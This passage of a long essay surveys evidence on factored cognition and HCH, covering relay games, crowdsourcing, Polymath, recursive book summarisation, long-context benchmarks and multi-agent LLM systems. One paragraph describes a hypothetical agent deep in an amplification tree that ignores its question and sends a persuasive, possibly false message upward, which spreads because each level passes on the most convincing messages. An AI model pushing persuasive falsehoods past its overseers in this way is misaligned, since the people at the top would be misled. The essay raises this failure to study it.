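A programmer in the discussion estimated, from a handful of projects with between one and 100 people, that a team's speed grows roughly with the square root of its size, so 100 people work ten times as fast as one. By this rule, the tree of 10,101 people working 15 minutes each would use 2,500 hours of labour to do what one person could do in about 25. That is very inefficient, but it is still 100 times what a single 15-minute agent can do. However, the rule comes from teams whose members stayed for months and talked to each other, and nobody knows whether it holds for a tree.

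### Whether a tree of copies would work like a company

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that people who were hopeful about factored cognition had not overlooked the obvious. Before anyone played the relay game, he had predicted that the problem about cubes would take at least 50 times as long as it took one person. That would be more than 250 hours of work by 1,500 players, five times the hours that Ought's volunteers later spent on all 40 problems. He did not expect the players to solve it unless one of them was expert enough to solve it in a single turn. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, though he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. He would have been considerably more optimistic if each player had 30 minutes.

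Shah remained hopeful because he saw large differences between a bureaucracy and a tree of AI systems. Employees often do not share their organisation's goals, whereas he imagined agents trained to do the task and nothing else. Large organisations must also follow outside rules that would not apply to a tree. Setting up a good protocol, meaning rules for who asks what and how to report it, takes a company a lot of work because every employee has to learn it. If all the agents are copies of one model, developers need to do this only once. Shah suspected, without much confidence, that the relay players would have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance.

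Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and said that testing it on people should be a high priority. He rejected Shah's argument that a large enough tree of agents could use strategies unlike those of any human organisation. If each agent asks two subquestions and developers repeat amplification and distillation 100 times, the final model approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰, though Shah granted that the approximation would probably be poor. In Wentworth's experience, bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and he wanted a reason to expect the trend to reverse.

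Shah agreed that making a group larger helps only if each increase in size improves results. A small group of 15-minute agents must do at least slightly better than one such agent, a medium group slightly better than a small one, and so on. For amplification, then, a relay only has to beat one person who stops after ten minutes, whereas Goldhaber and Evans compared it with one person who works until the problem is solved. The organisers estimated that a person with ten minutes would usually fail on these problems, so even a slow relay could do better. Nobody measured whether the relays did, and if the successful chains depended on someone who solved the problem in one turn, they did not beat one person working alone for ten minutes.

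Both men thought that small teams can beat individuals. Wentworth expected a small team of copies of himself to do far better than he does alone. He thought a larger group of copies would basically do fine too, but mainly because it would end up using only a few of its members. The remaining dispute is whether the gains continue when the team is enormous and each member has very little time.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, questioned whether the failings of companies are evidence about HCH. People in a company have different interests, even if most of them consciously try to help, and their time is expensive. Economic theories of the firm trace most inefficiencies to conflicts of interest. He argued that without those conflicts, most of the inefficiencies in these models would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist when people could work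 as independent contractors.

Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. Even people who share a goal need to know which work is worth doing and whose contribution made the difference, and prices help them find out. A member of the team that runs the LessWrong forum gave an example from his shared house early in the covid pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about visits and takeaway food. They then agreed that each of them could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took. The residents had trusted each other to be honest from the start, but they still spent far less time negotiating after the change.

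Wei Dai did not dispute that finding out other people's costs takes work, but he doubted that this would matter in a tree with unlimited free labour, and he asked why free labour and shared goals would not be enough. He was also sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth had claimed more than he had shown. Wentworth's best answer was his experience at start-ups of about 20 people, where coordination was a constant problem even though hardly anyone tried to claim undue credit. This is some evidence that shared goals are not enough, but it is weaker evidence about free labour, because start-ups don't have it.

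But free labour does not give any single agent more time. Someone in Ought's thought experiment who delegates all 100 permitted tasks has nine seconds to write each question and read its answer. More helpers can summarise the answers first, but the result then depends on the quality of the summaries, which is the difficulty that shared goals were supposed to remove.

Wentworth also described a fault that might appear only in very large trees. An agent far down might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. Agents at each level pass on the messages they find convincing, so those that reach the top will be the most persuasive of a vast number, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if every agent is honest. Wentworth would be much more optimistic if the agents could run experiments, which would let them reject persuasive falsehoods.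 No relay with human players has come close to the size at which this fault would appear.

### Crowd work with a division designed in advance

The relay players had to work out how to divide the problem while they were solving it. Crowdsourcing researchers, who recruit large numbers of people online for short paid tasks, usually design the division themselves. Their studies are therefore better evidence about whether a workable division exists than about whether bounded agents would find it.

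In *CrowdForge* (2011), Aniket Kittur and colleagues had workers write short encyclopedia articles. One worker wrote an outline, others each collected a fact for one heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Each article took about 36 tasks and cost a little over $3. Readers rated these articles somewhat higher than articles by individuals who were paid about the same amount to write a whole article.

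*The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), on which Kittur also worked, addresses questions that require combining advice from many sources. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study gave the example "How do I unclog my bathroom drain?" According to the paper, earlier projects such as Wikipedia relied on a few people to keep track of the whole. In the researchers' prototype, every worker saw only a part, and software combined the parts into one answer. The engineering company Bosch, whose researcher Ji Eun Kim co-wrote the paper, found this promising enough to extend the system to diagnostic and repair services.

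That is quite close to what factored cognition describes, and it weakens the claim that somebody has to hold an overall view. But practical advice may be one of the easier cases. Instructions for using a plunger seldom change what someone should write about drain cleaner, so few facts need to be considered together.

Solving a mystery is harder because the clues matter only in combination. In *CrowdIA*, Li, Luther and North (2018) divided an intelligence analyst's work into five steps: find the relevant documents, extract the important information, organise it into profiles, compare the profiles to form hypotheses, and write up the best one. Within each step, each worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw one slice of the material and a line about the overall task. The workers solved an easy mystery and a moderate one, and came one step short of solving a difficult one.

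In their preliminary trials, before the design improved, some workers drew diagrams linking people, places and events, and later workers had to build hypotheses from them. The later workers struggled to understand the diagrams, which had no obvious starting point and left much of the reasoning behind them unstated. Their hypotheses missed key findings or contradicted the evidence. Workers also tended to start new diagrams instead of revising old ones, much as relay players repeated earlier work, but they did improve each other's written conclusions.

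Li and colleagues replaced the diagrams with fixed labels and required workers to record who, what, where and when in separate boxes. This worked because the designers already knew which kinds of facts matter in a crime story. They had also watched individuals attempt the mysteries first. Everyone who worked on the difficult one had needed to go back and revise an earlier step, which workers can't do in a pipeline that runs only forwards.

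More context also seems to help. Li and colleagues cite an earlier system, Crowdlines, whose designers found that workers merging topics produced better results and finished faster when they saw more of the material and received less guidance. This favours larger workspaces but doesn't establish how large they need to be.

Some researchers have also asked crowd workers to decide how to divide the task. Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann built Turkomatic (2012), a system in which a worker who receives a task can either do it or split it into smaller tasks for others, who have the same choice. The system was only partially successful when workers did all the planning, but the results improved substantially when the person who had set the task could watch the plan develop and correct it. At least for these workers, it evidently still helped to have someone who could see the whole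 task.

For *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six online teams. Each team had to develop a website by following a planned sequence of tasks. The plans helped the workers coordinate, but often prevented them from changing course when the work didn't go as expected. Since complex work generally requires such changes, the researchers suggested that fixed workflows may not be able to accomplish it at all.

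A study of six teams without a comparison group can't establish a limit of that kind, and a tree is more flexible than the workflows in the study. An agent can ask new subquestions once it has seen the answers to earlier ones. But an agent that receives the wrong question can't rewrite it. It can only report the problem in its answer and hope that the agent above understands and asks something better. If the mistake was made five levels up, the report could be lost in any of five rounds of summarising. Agents in a tree can therefore change the plan, but this gets harder the further the agent who notices the mistake is from the agent who made it.

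### Small contributions with everything in view

Professional mathematicians have solved research problems by combining very small contributions. In early 2009 Timothy Gowers began an experiment called the Polymath project, inviting readers of his blog to look together for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem concerns a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. A player who marks a fixed fraction of the squares, say one in a hundred, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. The existing proof used advanced techniques from another field, and Gowers hoped for an elementary one. He asked participants to post half-formed ideas instead of developing them alone.

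Gowers and Michael Nielsen reported later that year that 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, totaling 170,000 words, in 37 days and found a proof. The comments averaged a little over 200 words, about as much as a bounded agent might return from a workspace.

However, the participants could read as much as they liked. Just reading the whole discussion takes more than 11 hours at 250 words a minute, so a relay player with ten minutes would read about 1.5 per cent of it. Participants also stayed for weeks, remembered earlier exchanges and could question each other, and the project kept summaries and a wiki for those who had fallen behind. Polymath is therefore good evidence that people can make progress in small steps, but we don't know whether they could have done so with a small working context, because nobody tried the same problem with mathematicians who saw only a few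 comments each.

A later Polymath project came closer to actually dividing the problem. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. His proof shifts a pattern of k numbers along the number line and shows that, if k is large enough, the pattern contains at least two primes at infinitely many positions. The gap between those primes cannot exceed the width of the pattern. This left three tasks for anyone who wanted to prove a smaller gap: sharpen an estimate of how evenly primes are distributed, use the estimate to reduce k, and find the narrowest suitable pattern with k numbers.

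People could work on one job knowing little more about the others than a few numbers. Together they brought k down from 3.5 million to 632 and the gap to 4,680. This is about as favourable a case for factored cognition as research mathematics is likely to offer, but the division into jobs came from the structure of a proof that one person had already found. Later in 2013 James Maynard, working separately, reduced the gap to 600 with a new method, which the project then used to reach 246. His method did not need the sharper estimate, so one of the three jobs was no longer necessary.

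## Language models that read long texts whole or in pieces

Researchers can test the argument for a large working context more directly with language models and long documents than with groups of people. They can give a model a whole novel, or cut the novel into pieces, have the same model read each piece separately, and combine the results. The model's knowledge and skill stay the same, and only the amount it reads at once changes. The most it can read at once is its *context window*, which developers measure in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens of English are roughly 750 words.

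### A tree that summarises novels

In 2021 a language model could not read a novel whole. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, so it could read only a few pages at once. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), including Christiano, split book summarisation into a tree of smaller tasks. They wanted to find out whether people could supervise a task that takes too long to judge directly. People took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it, but working on one small part of the task was over 50 times faster.

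A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Most books needed three rounds of merging. At each step the model's input also included as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, which gave it some information about the story so far but none about what came later.

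Labellers trained the model one step at a time, by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree. After the first round of summarizing, that text was made of summaries, so labellers treated any earlier mistake as fact. Wu and colleagues wanted labellers to be able to check the original book, which would have given the tree something like pointers. They put this off, mainly because the models could read so little at once.

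For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

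Some errors clearly came from lost context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and credited one with another's actions. Summaries could also omit a book's main subject. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

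Wu and colleagues thought task decomposition might be "fundamentally limiting". A detail in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter, and love or resentment may build up through signs too small to include in any chapter summary. The researchers thought a model that learned how to divide a book might avoid some of these problems, but it might still miss signs scattered across the book.

In a small trial, Wu and colleagues ran the summarisation tree again with a question about the book added at every step. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the result, compared with 10 from the ordinary summaries. So a good part of the loss probably came from summarising before anyone knew the question. But adding the question requires another pass through the whole book for each new one, and it helps only if someone thinks of the right question.

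### Merging summaries or updating one

A tree of model calls can summarise a novel by summarising its sections separately and merging the results. Another method is to go through the book in order and keep revising a single summary. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared the two methods on 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens. They suspected that merging would produce more confusing summaries, because the model would summarise later passages without the context of earlier ones.

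They found the opposite. Four annotators marked everything that confused them in summaries by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and found 840 errors in the summaries the model had updated as it went along and 353 in the merged ones. The most common error was mentioning a person or thing without explaining who or what it was, which happened about 7 times per 100 sentences with updating and 4 times with merging. Merging did better on every type of error except contradictions, where the two methods were almost equal.

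Chang and colleagues think updating did worse than merging because each step is more complicated. The model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the summary, whereas merging only requires it to summarise or combine. The number of steps also matters. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, an average book takes about 93 updates. When Anthropic's Claude 2 read 88,000 tokens at a time, it needed about three, and the share of its sentences without errors rose from 78.6 to 90.9 per cent. With merging, the share was about 90 per cent at both sizes.

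This is weaker evidence for trees than it looks, because the annotators read only the summaries. A summary that mistook a dance for a marriage proposal could still get full marks if it was easy to follow. Annotators also preferred the updated summaries for detail by 83 per cent to 11, though they narrowly preferred the merged ones overall. Merging may therefore have avoided some confusion by leaving out more detail.

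When Claude 2 read the larger pieces, it tended to leave out important events from the beginning or middle of its input. From a novel about several generations of a family, it omitted the first generation's story entirely.

### When the whole novel fits

By 2024 several models had context windows large enough for an entire novel. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models could reason about what they read. People who had recently read a book wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. The test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books. One true claim is that a character cannot work out what type of portal a key from a wooden chest opens. A model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

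Readers who checked 152 individual claims agreed with the intended answer on 148 of them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, correctly judged 55.8 per cent of the pairs it attempted. Of 121 pairs that annotators examined, almost half required reasoning about the whole book, 40 per cent required a longer passage, and 12 per cent required only a sentence or two. On average, models correctly judged 41.6 per cent of the whole-book pairs and 59.8 per cent of those that required only a sentence or two.

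These scores are from mid-2024 and are weak evidence of how well current models read novels. They do show that a model can make poor use of a text that fits in its window. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo had scored 100 per cent on a test of finding an unrelated sentence hidden in a long text, but the version tested on NoCha scored only 40.2 per cent. In many such tests the hidden sentence shares words with the question, so a model can find it by simple matching. *NoLiMa* removed most of this overlap and tested 13 models that supposedly handled long inputs. The models did well on short texts, but their accuracy fell substantially as the texts grew longer.

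Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o excerpts instead of the whole book. A search program ranked excerpts of about 285 words by how well their words matched the claim. With the top five excerpts, the model got 28.9 per cent of the pairs right, barely better than guessing. On the same pairs, it got 51.0 per cent with the top 50, about a seventh of an average book, and 58.2 per cent with the whole book. Reading the whole book helped, but less than one might expect given how many claims can't be checked without it. The comparison understates what a tree could do, because the model could not look up anything else after reading the excerpts.

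### Three sources of error

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the ways in which a divided reading can go wrong. In their set-up, each worker reads one piece of a text and reports to a manager, which combines the reports. They measure how much of the ideal score the system keeps, as a product of three fractions:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model)

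The task fraction is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every worker wrote the best report the rules allow and an ideal manager combined them. It falls when the meaning of one piece depends on another. The merging fraction is the share of that score the actual manager keeps when given the same reports. The model fraction is the share that then remains after the workers' mistakes, which usually become more frequent as their pieces get longer. If the three fractions are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system keeps their product, about 68 per cent of the ideal score.

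Taking the negative logarithm of each fraction turns the product into a sum of losses, which makes it easier to see how they grow with length. Xu and colleagues prove that division eventually wins under two assumptions: the loss from reading a text whole grows faster than the text's length, and the loss from dividing it grows at most in proportion to the length. Suppose that t is the length in units of 10,000 tokens, that a single reading loses 0.01t², and that a divided reading loses 0.1 + 0.03t. With these invented numbers, the share of the ideal score that each method keeps is:

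| Length of text | Read whole | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 96% | 85% |
| 50,000 tokens | 78% | 78% |
| 100,000 tokens | 37% | 67% |
| 200,000 tokens | 2% | 50% |

Reading the text whole works better below 50,000 tokens, because dividing it worsens the results by a fixed amount. Above that length, the model makes so many more errors on the whole text that dividing it works better.

Xu and colleagues found a similar decline when models had to pick out, say, the third-largest number in a long list. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, was right 71 per cent of the time with lists of 1,000 tokens but only 11 per cent with lists of 128,000. When they cut the longest lists into pieces of 32,000 tokens, it got 55 per cent. That beat the full GPT-4o, which got 33 per cent when it read those lists whole.

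The division depends on giving the workers the right instructions. If the question asks for the second-smallest number, each worker has to report the two smallest numbers in its piece, not just the second-smallest, because the answer may be the smallest number in its piece. Xu and colleagues had another language model rewrite the question for the workers, and it found this solution without help. In their tests, such instructions produced better results than giving every worker the original question. This is modest evidence that a model can find a workable division, though any programmer could have divided this problem.

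The proof assumes that the losses from dividing stay manageable, so it is less informative about problems that resist division. Its assumption about reading a text whole also does not always fit the data. When the lists doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the loss grew by a factor of about 2.6 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but only 1.8 for GPT-4o, which is slower than the growth in length. With better models, dividing a text may therefore outperform reading it whole only at much greater lengths.

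The task fraction also depends on what the workers are allowed to report. A low value could mean that the problem is hard to divide, or only that the reports are too short or leave out needed information. The framework helps locate errors, but it cannot show that no good division exists.

### Keeping the text outside the window

The methods described so far divide the text before the model has read it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model choose the pieces. A program stores the text as a variable in the Python programming language. The main model is initially given only the question, the length of the text, a short sample and instructions for opening the rest. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other copies of itself or to a smaller model. The answers are stored in further variables, which the main model can inspect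 or combine before its next step.

The variable works much like one of Ought's pointers, and the calls work like subquestions. But the workspaces are far larger than Ought had in mind, since each call can process about 500,000 characters, the length of a novel.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5, whose window holds 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls. One test asks questions whose answers require information from several of 1,000 documents. Another, called OOLONG, gives the model a long list of questions and asks about the whole list, which requires it to classify nearly every entry by what it asks for, such as a person or a place. A harder version asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per task:

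| Method | 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Entries (131,000 tokens) | Pairs of entries (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text whole | 0 (does not fit) | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Summarise whenever the window fills | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| Code without calls | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| Code with one level of calls | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
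| Code with three levels of calls | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the documents only because it could not load them. The other two tests are more informative, because the text fitted easily and GPT-5 still did worse when it read everything at once. Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the text. GPT-5 could find a single hidden phrase in very long texts, but its performance declined faster with length when it had to use every entry, and faster still when it had to use every pair of entries. Beyond about 16,000 tokens, a small part of GPT-5's context window, the recursive method was consistently better.

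The result for pairs is consistent with the earlier count of how many contexts it takes to bring every pair of facts together, because no model has to compare the pairs here. Once each entry has a label, a few lines of code can compare all the labels with very little computation. This works when a short label contains everything about an entry that matters for the comparison, but it would not help a detective who does not know which labels to use.

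Code accounts for much of the improvement. Even without calls to another model, the recursive method scored 43.9 on pairs, against 0.1 for a single reading. On the plain list, code alone scored 36, worse than reading the text whole, because it had to classify questions by keywords. Adding the calls raised the score to 56. OpenCode, a programming agent, scored 94.0 on the documents when it could keep them in a file, slightly better than the recursive method, but only 4.8 on pairs.

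More levels of delegation did not always help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, scored 48 on the list with one level of calls and 32 with three. The model often made mistakes in its code, and these had more chances to spread in deeper trees. Costs varied widely between runs. A typical run cost less than a single reading by GPT-5, but a few long, unsuccessful runs raised the average cost above that of a GPT-5 reading.

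Zhang and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that finding a division can be harder than using one. They tried the method on long reasoning problems made up of subproblems that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 26 per cent of the mathematics problems on its own and only 5.6 per cent when it had to manage code and calls. With hints about how to divide the problems, it solved 32 per cent. In computer science the figures were 40.4, 11.0 and 46.0 per cent. The model could use a good division but rarely found one without help. In logic and chess, the method greatly improved the results even without hints.

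Models may get better at working recursively with training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one working recursively, and its scores on their four main tests rose by a median of 28 per cent, although the examples came from other tasks. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn a stricter form of the method, which is very close to Ought's original workspace. The model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, uses only what is in that context, and returns only the answer.

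### What a single reading can add

Splitting a long text into pieces works best when a model can judge each piece on its own and a known rule combines the results, as in finding a number in a list, counting types of question, or searching a large collection for a few facts. Reading the whole text at once is simpler for short texts and has an advantage when one part changes the meaning of another.

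In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, models read 128,000 tokens of dialogue with one character's name removed and had to work out who it was. The clues lay in how the characters talked to and about each other. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18 per cent when it read the whole script, 17 per cent with two pieces of 64,000 tokens, and 4 per cent with pieces of 1,000. Cutting the script into small pieces evidently removed something the model needed, but cutting it in half made almost no difference. Access to the whole script was still far from enough, since 18 per cent is a poor score.

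On questions about a book, the same model scored 0.56 out of 1 when it read the text whole, 0.63 with pieces of 16,000 tokens and 0.44 with pieces of 1,000. This result favours moderately large workspaces over both extremes. Even the 1,000-token pieces are longer than the sentence or two that most of Ought's examples allowed.

These experiments leave the sceptics' best case largely untested. The recursive method did well on lists, documents and code, where it is fairly clear what to look for. Zhang and colleagues did not try it on NoCha's claims about whole books, which are harder because a reader may have to remember a minor event and see it differently 200 pages later. A fair comparison would give the same current model each novel whole and in pieces, and let the recursive version return to the text any number of times.

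## Teams of language-model agents compared with a single agent

Two people can read different chapters of a book independently, but if they write different chapters at the same time, they may contradict each other. Software companies face this problem when they divide work among language-model *agents*, which are models that work through a task by using tools such as a search engine or a code editor and choosing what to do next based on the results. Each agent has its own context window and knows about the others' work only from messages and shared files.

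### Agents that read and agents that write

In June 2025 two companies published apparently opposite advice about teams of agents within a day of each other. One was Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin. In Cognition's article, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagined a team of agents copying *Flappy Bird*, a simple game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent assigned the background misunderstands its instructions and makes something like *Super Mario Bros.*, while another agent makes a bird that moves nothing like the original.

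Sending both agents the full request might prevent these mistakes, but the bird and the background could still end up in different styles, because neither agent can see what the other is drawing. Yan concluded that every action involves unstated decisions, which may conflict when agents work in parallel. He recommended a single agent that does everything in order. If its context window fills up, another model can compress the history.

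This objection differs from the one about large working contexts because choosing a visual style doesn't require considering many facts together. Several styles would do, as long as both agents use the same one. A lead agent could specify the style in one sentence in advance, but the difficulty is foreseeing which decisions will need settling.

Yan gave no measurements. The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported that a team of agents scored 90.2 per cent higher on the company's internal test than its lead model, Claude Opus 4, did alone. In the team, a lead agent plans a search, several subagents carry out parts of it at the same time, and the lead agent combines their findings. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent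 searched slowly, one step after another, and failed.

But the team probably did much more work. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores. The 90.2 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the work and how much came from doing more of it. Anthropic was also describing its own product, and Yan was defending the design of his.

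The two companies disagreed less than their advice suggests. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents, because few parts of it can be done in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating. Yan did not object to subagents that only answer questions for a main agent. Agents editing the same program can damage each other's work, whereas agents searching the same website only waste effort.

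Teams of agents needed careful instructions even for research. When Anthropic's lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Results improved when the lead agent gave each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, suggested sources and clear limits. Anthropic also recommends that subagents save long results in files and send back only a reference, like one of Ought's pointers, because details are lost when one agent retells what another found.

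### The same budget for one agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on an equal budget. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the same tools and instructions, and an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. The teams had four designs:

- *Independent* agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
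- In a *centralised* team, a coordinator divides the task and checks the results.
- *Decentralised* agents discuss the task with each other until they agree.
- A *hybrid* team has a coordinator and also lets the workers talk to each other.

The table shows how often a single agent succeeded on each of six kinds of task, and how much the success rate changed, in relative terms, with the worst and best team designs:

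| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations, and a coordinator could combine their reports. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the stone into place. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent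 could already see the inventory.

The crafting result is good evidence that dividing a task badly hurts performance. It is weaker evidence that dividing such tasks must hurt performance, since a coordinator could have given the whole job to one worker. The token budget was also very small. Four agents sharing 4,800 tokens have about 900 words each, including their messages to each other, whereas a tree can grow by adding calls.

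Teams did better in one respect that matters to the argument about context, as they less often failed to use a fact that they had established earlier. Kim and colleagues found that the rate of this error was 8.3 per cent for centralised teams and between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent for single agents. A coordinator that collects the findings can evidently help agents use them.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The evidence for this threshold is fairly weak. Single agents scored below it on command-line work, where teams brought almost no benefit, and above it on office work, where the best team still helped slightly. The statistical term behind the threshold was only suggestive after correction for testing many terms at once. Their statistical model picked the best design in 87 per cent of held-out cases,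 but those cases came from the same six benchmarks. For software faults and command-line work, each combination of language model and design was tested on only 20 problems.

Larger teams also spent more effort on coordination. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, though this measures efficiency, not the quality of the result.

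If 10,101 agents can all talk to each other, there are 51 million possible pairwise conversations. If they are arranged in a tree, where agents talk only to those directly above and below them, there are 10,100. This is a good reason not to assume that the overhead of an open discussion also applies to a tree. But in the small teams that Kim and colleagues tested, centralised teams took slightly more turns than decentralised ones, because the coordinator went through several rounds with its workers.

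### A million moves without an error

The risk of failure also grows with the length of a task, whether one agent or many carry it out. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and any mistake ruins the result, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used small steps to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six discs (31 or 63 moves), but beyond that their success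 rate fell to zero. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each agent in MAKER chooses one move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disc, and it returns its move and the new position. A program passes these to the next agent, which receives no other information about earlier moves.

To catch mistakes, the program puts the same question to several agents separately and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, in which it loses. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance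 of accepting the right answer is therefore:

P(right) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, the odds of a right decision are 99 to 1 for a single vote, 9,801 to 1 for a lead of two and about 970,000 to 1 for a lead of three. The chance of completing a whole task without an error is then:

| Number of steps | One vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
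| 10,000 | almost 0 | 36% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 36% | 99% |

At this level of accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The number of votes per step therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, and the total number of votes for s steps grows in proportion to s × log s. This is a strong answer to the objection that errors must overwhelm any long chain of small steps.

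Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model that made a mistake roughly once in 1,000 steps. A lead of three votes was enough. The program also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because these were often signs of faulty reasoning. With these precautions, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently. They mostly did, but one step needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for that step, the agents mistook the bottom disc on a peg for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but if most agents had made this mistake, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such step is enough to ruin the result in a task that tolerates no errors.

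Voting also works better when the task is split into small pieces, because agents that each choose a long series of moves rarely agree on all of them. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, at 99 per cent accuracy per move, giving each agent 10 moves costs only about 10 per cent more than giving each agent one. With 100 moves it costs 2.7 times as much, and with 1,000 about 23,000 times as much. So even on this account, a workspace can cover considerably more than a single step.

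The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The positions of the 20 discs contain almost everything an agent needs to know about the past, so a short message is enough. Meyerson and colleagues also provided the strategy, which has two rules: move the smallest disc one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the remaining turns make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test what they call *execution*, carrying out a known method reliably, and deliberately left out what they call *insight*, coming up with ideas, plans and strategies.

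MAKER is evidence for factored cognition where a good way to divide the task is already known. Meyerson and colleagues ask whether some important problems have no such division, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

### Agents that choose the division

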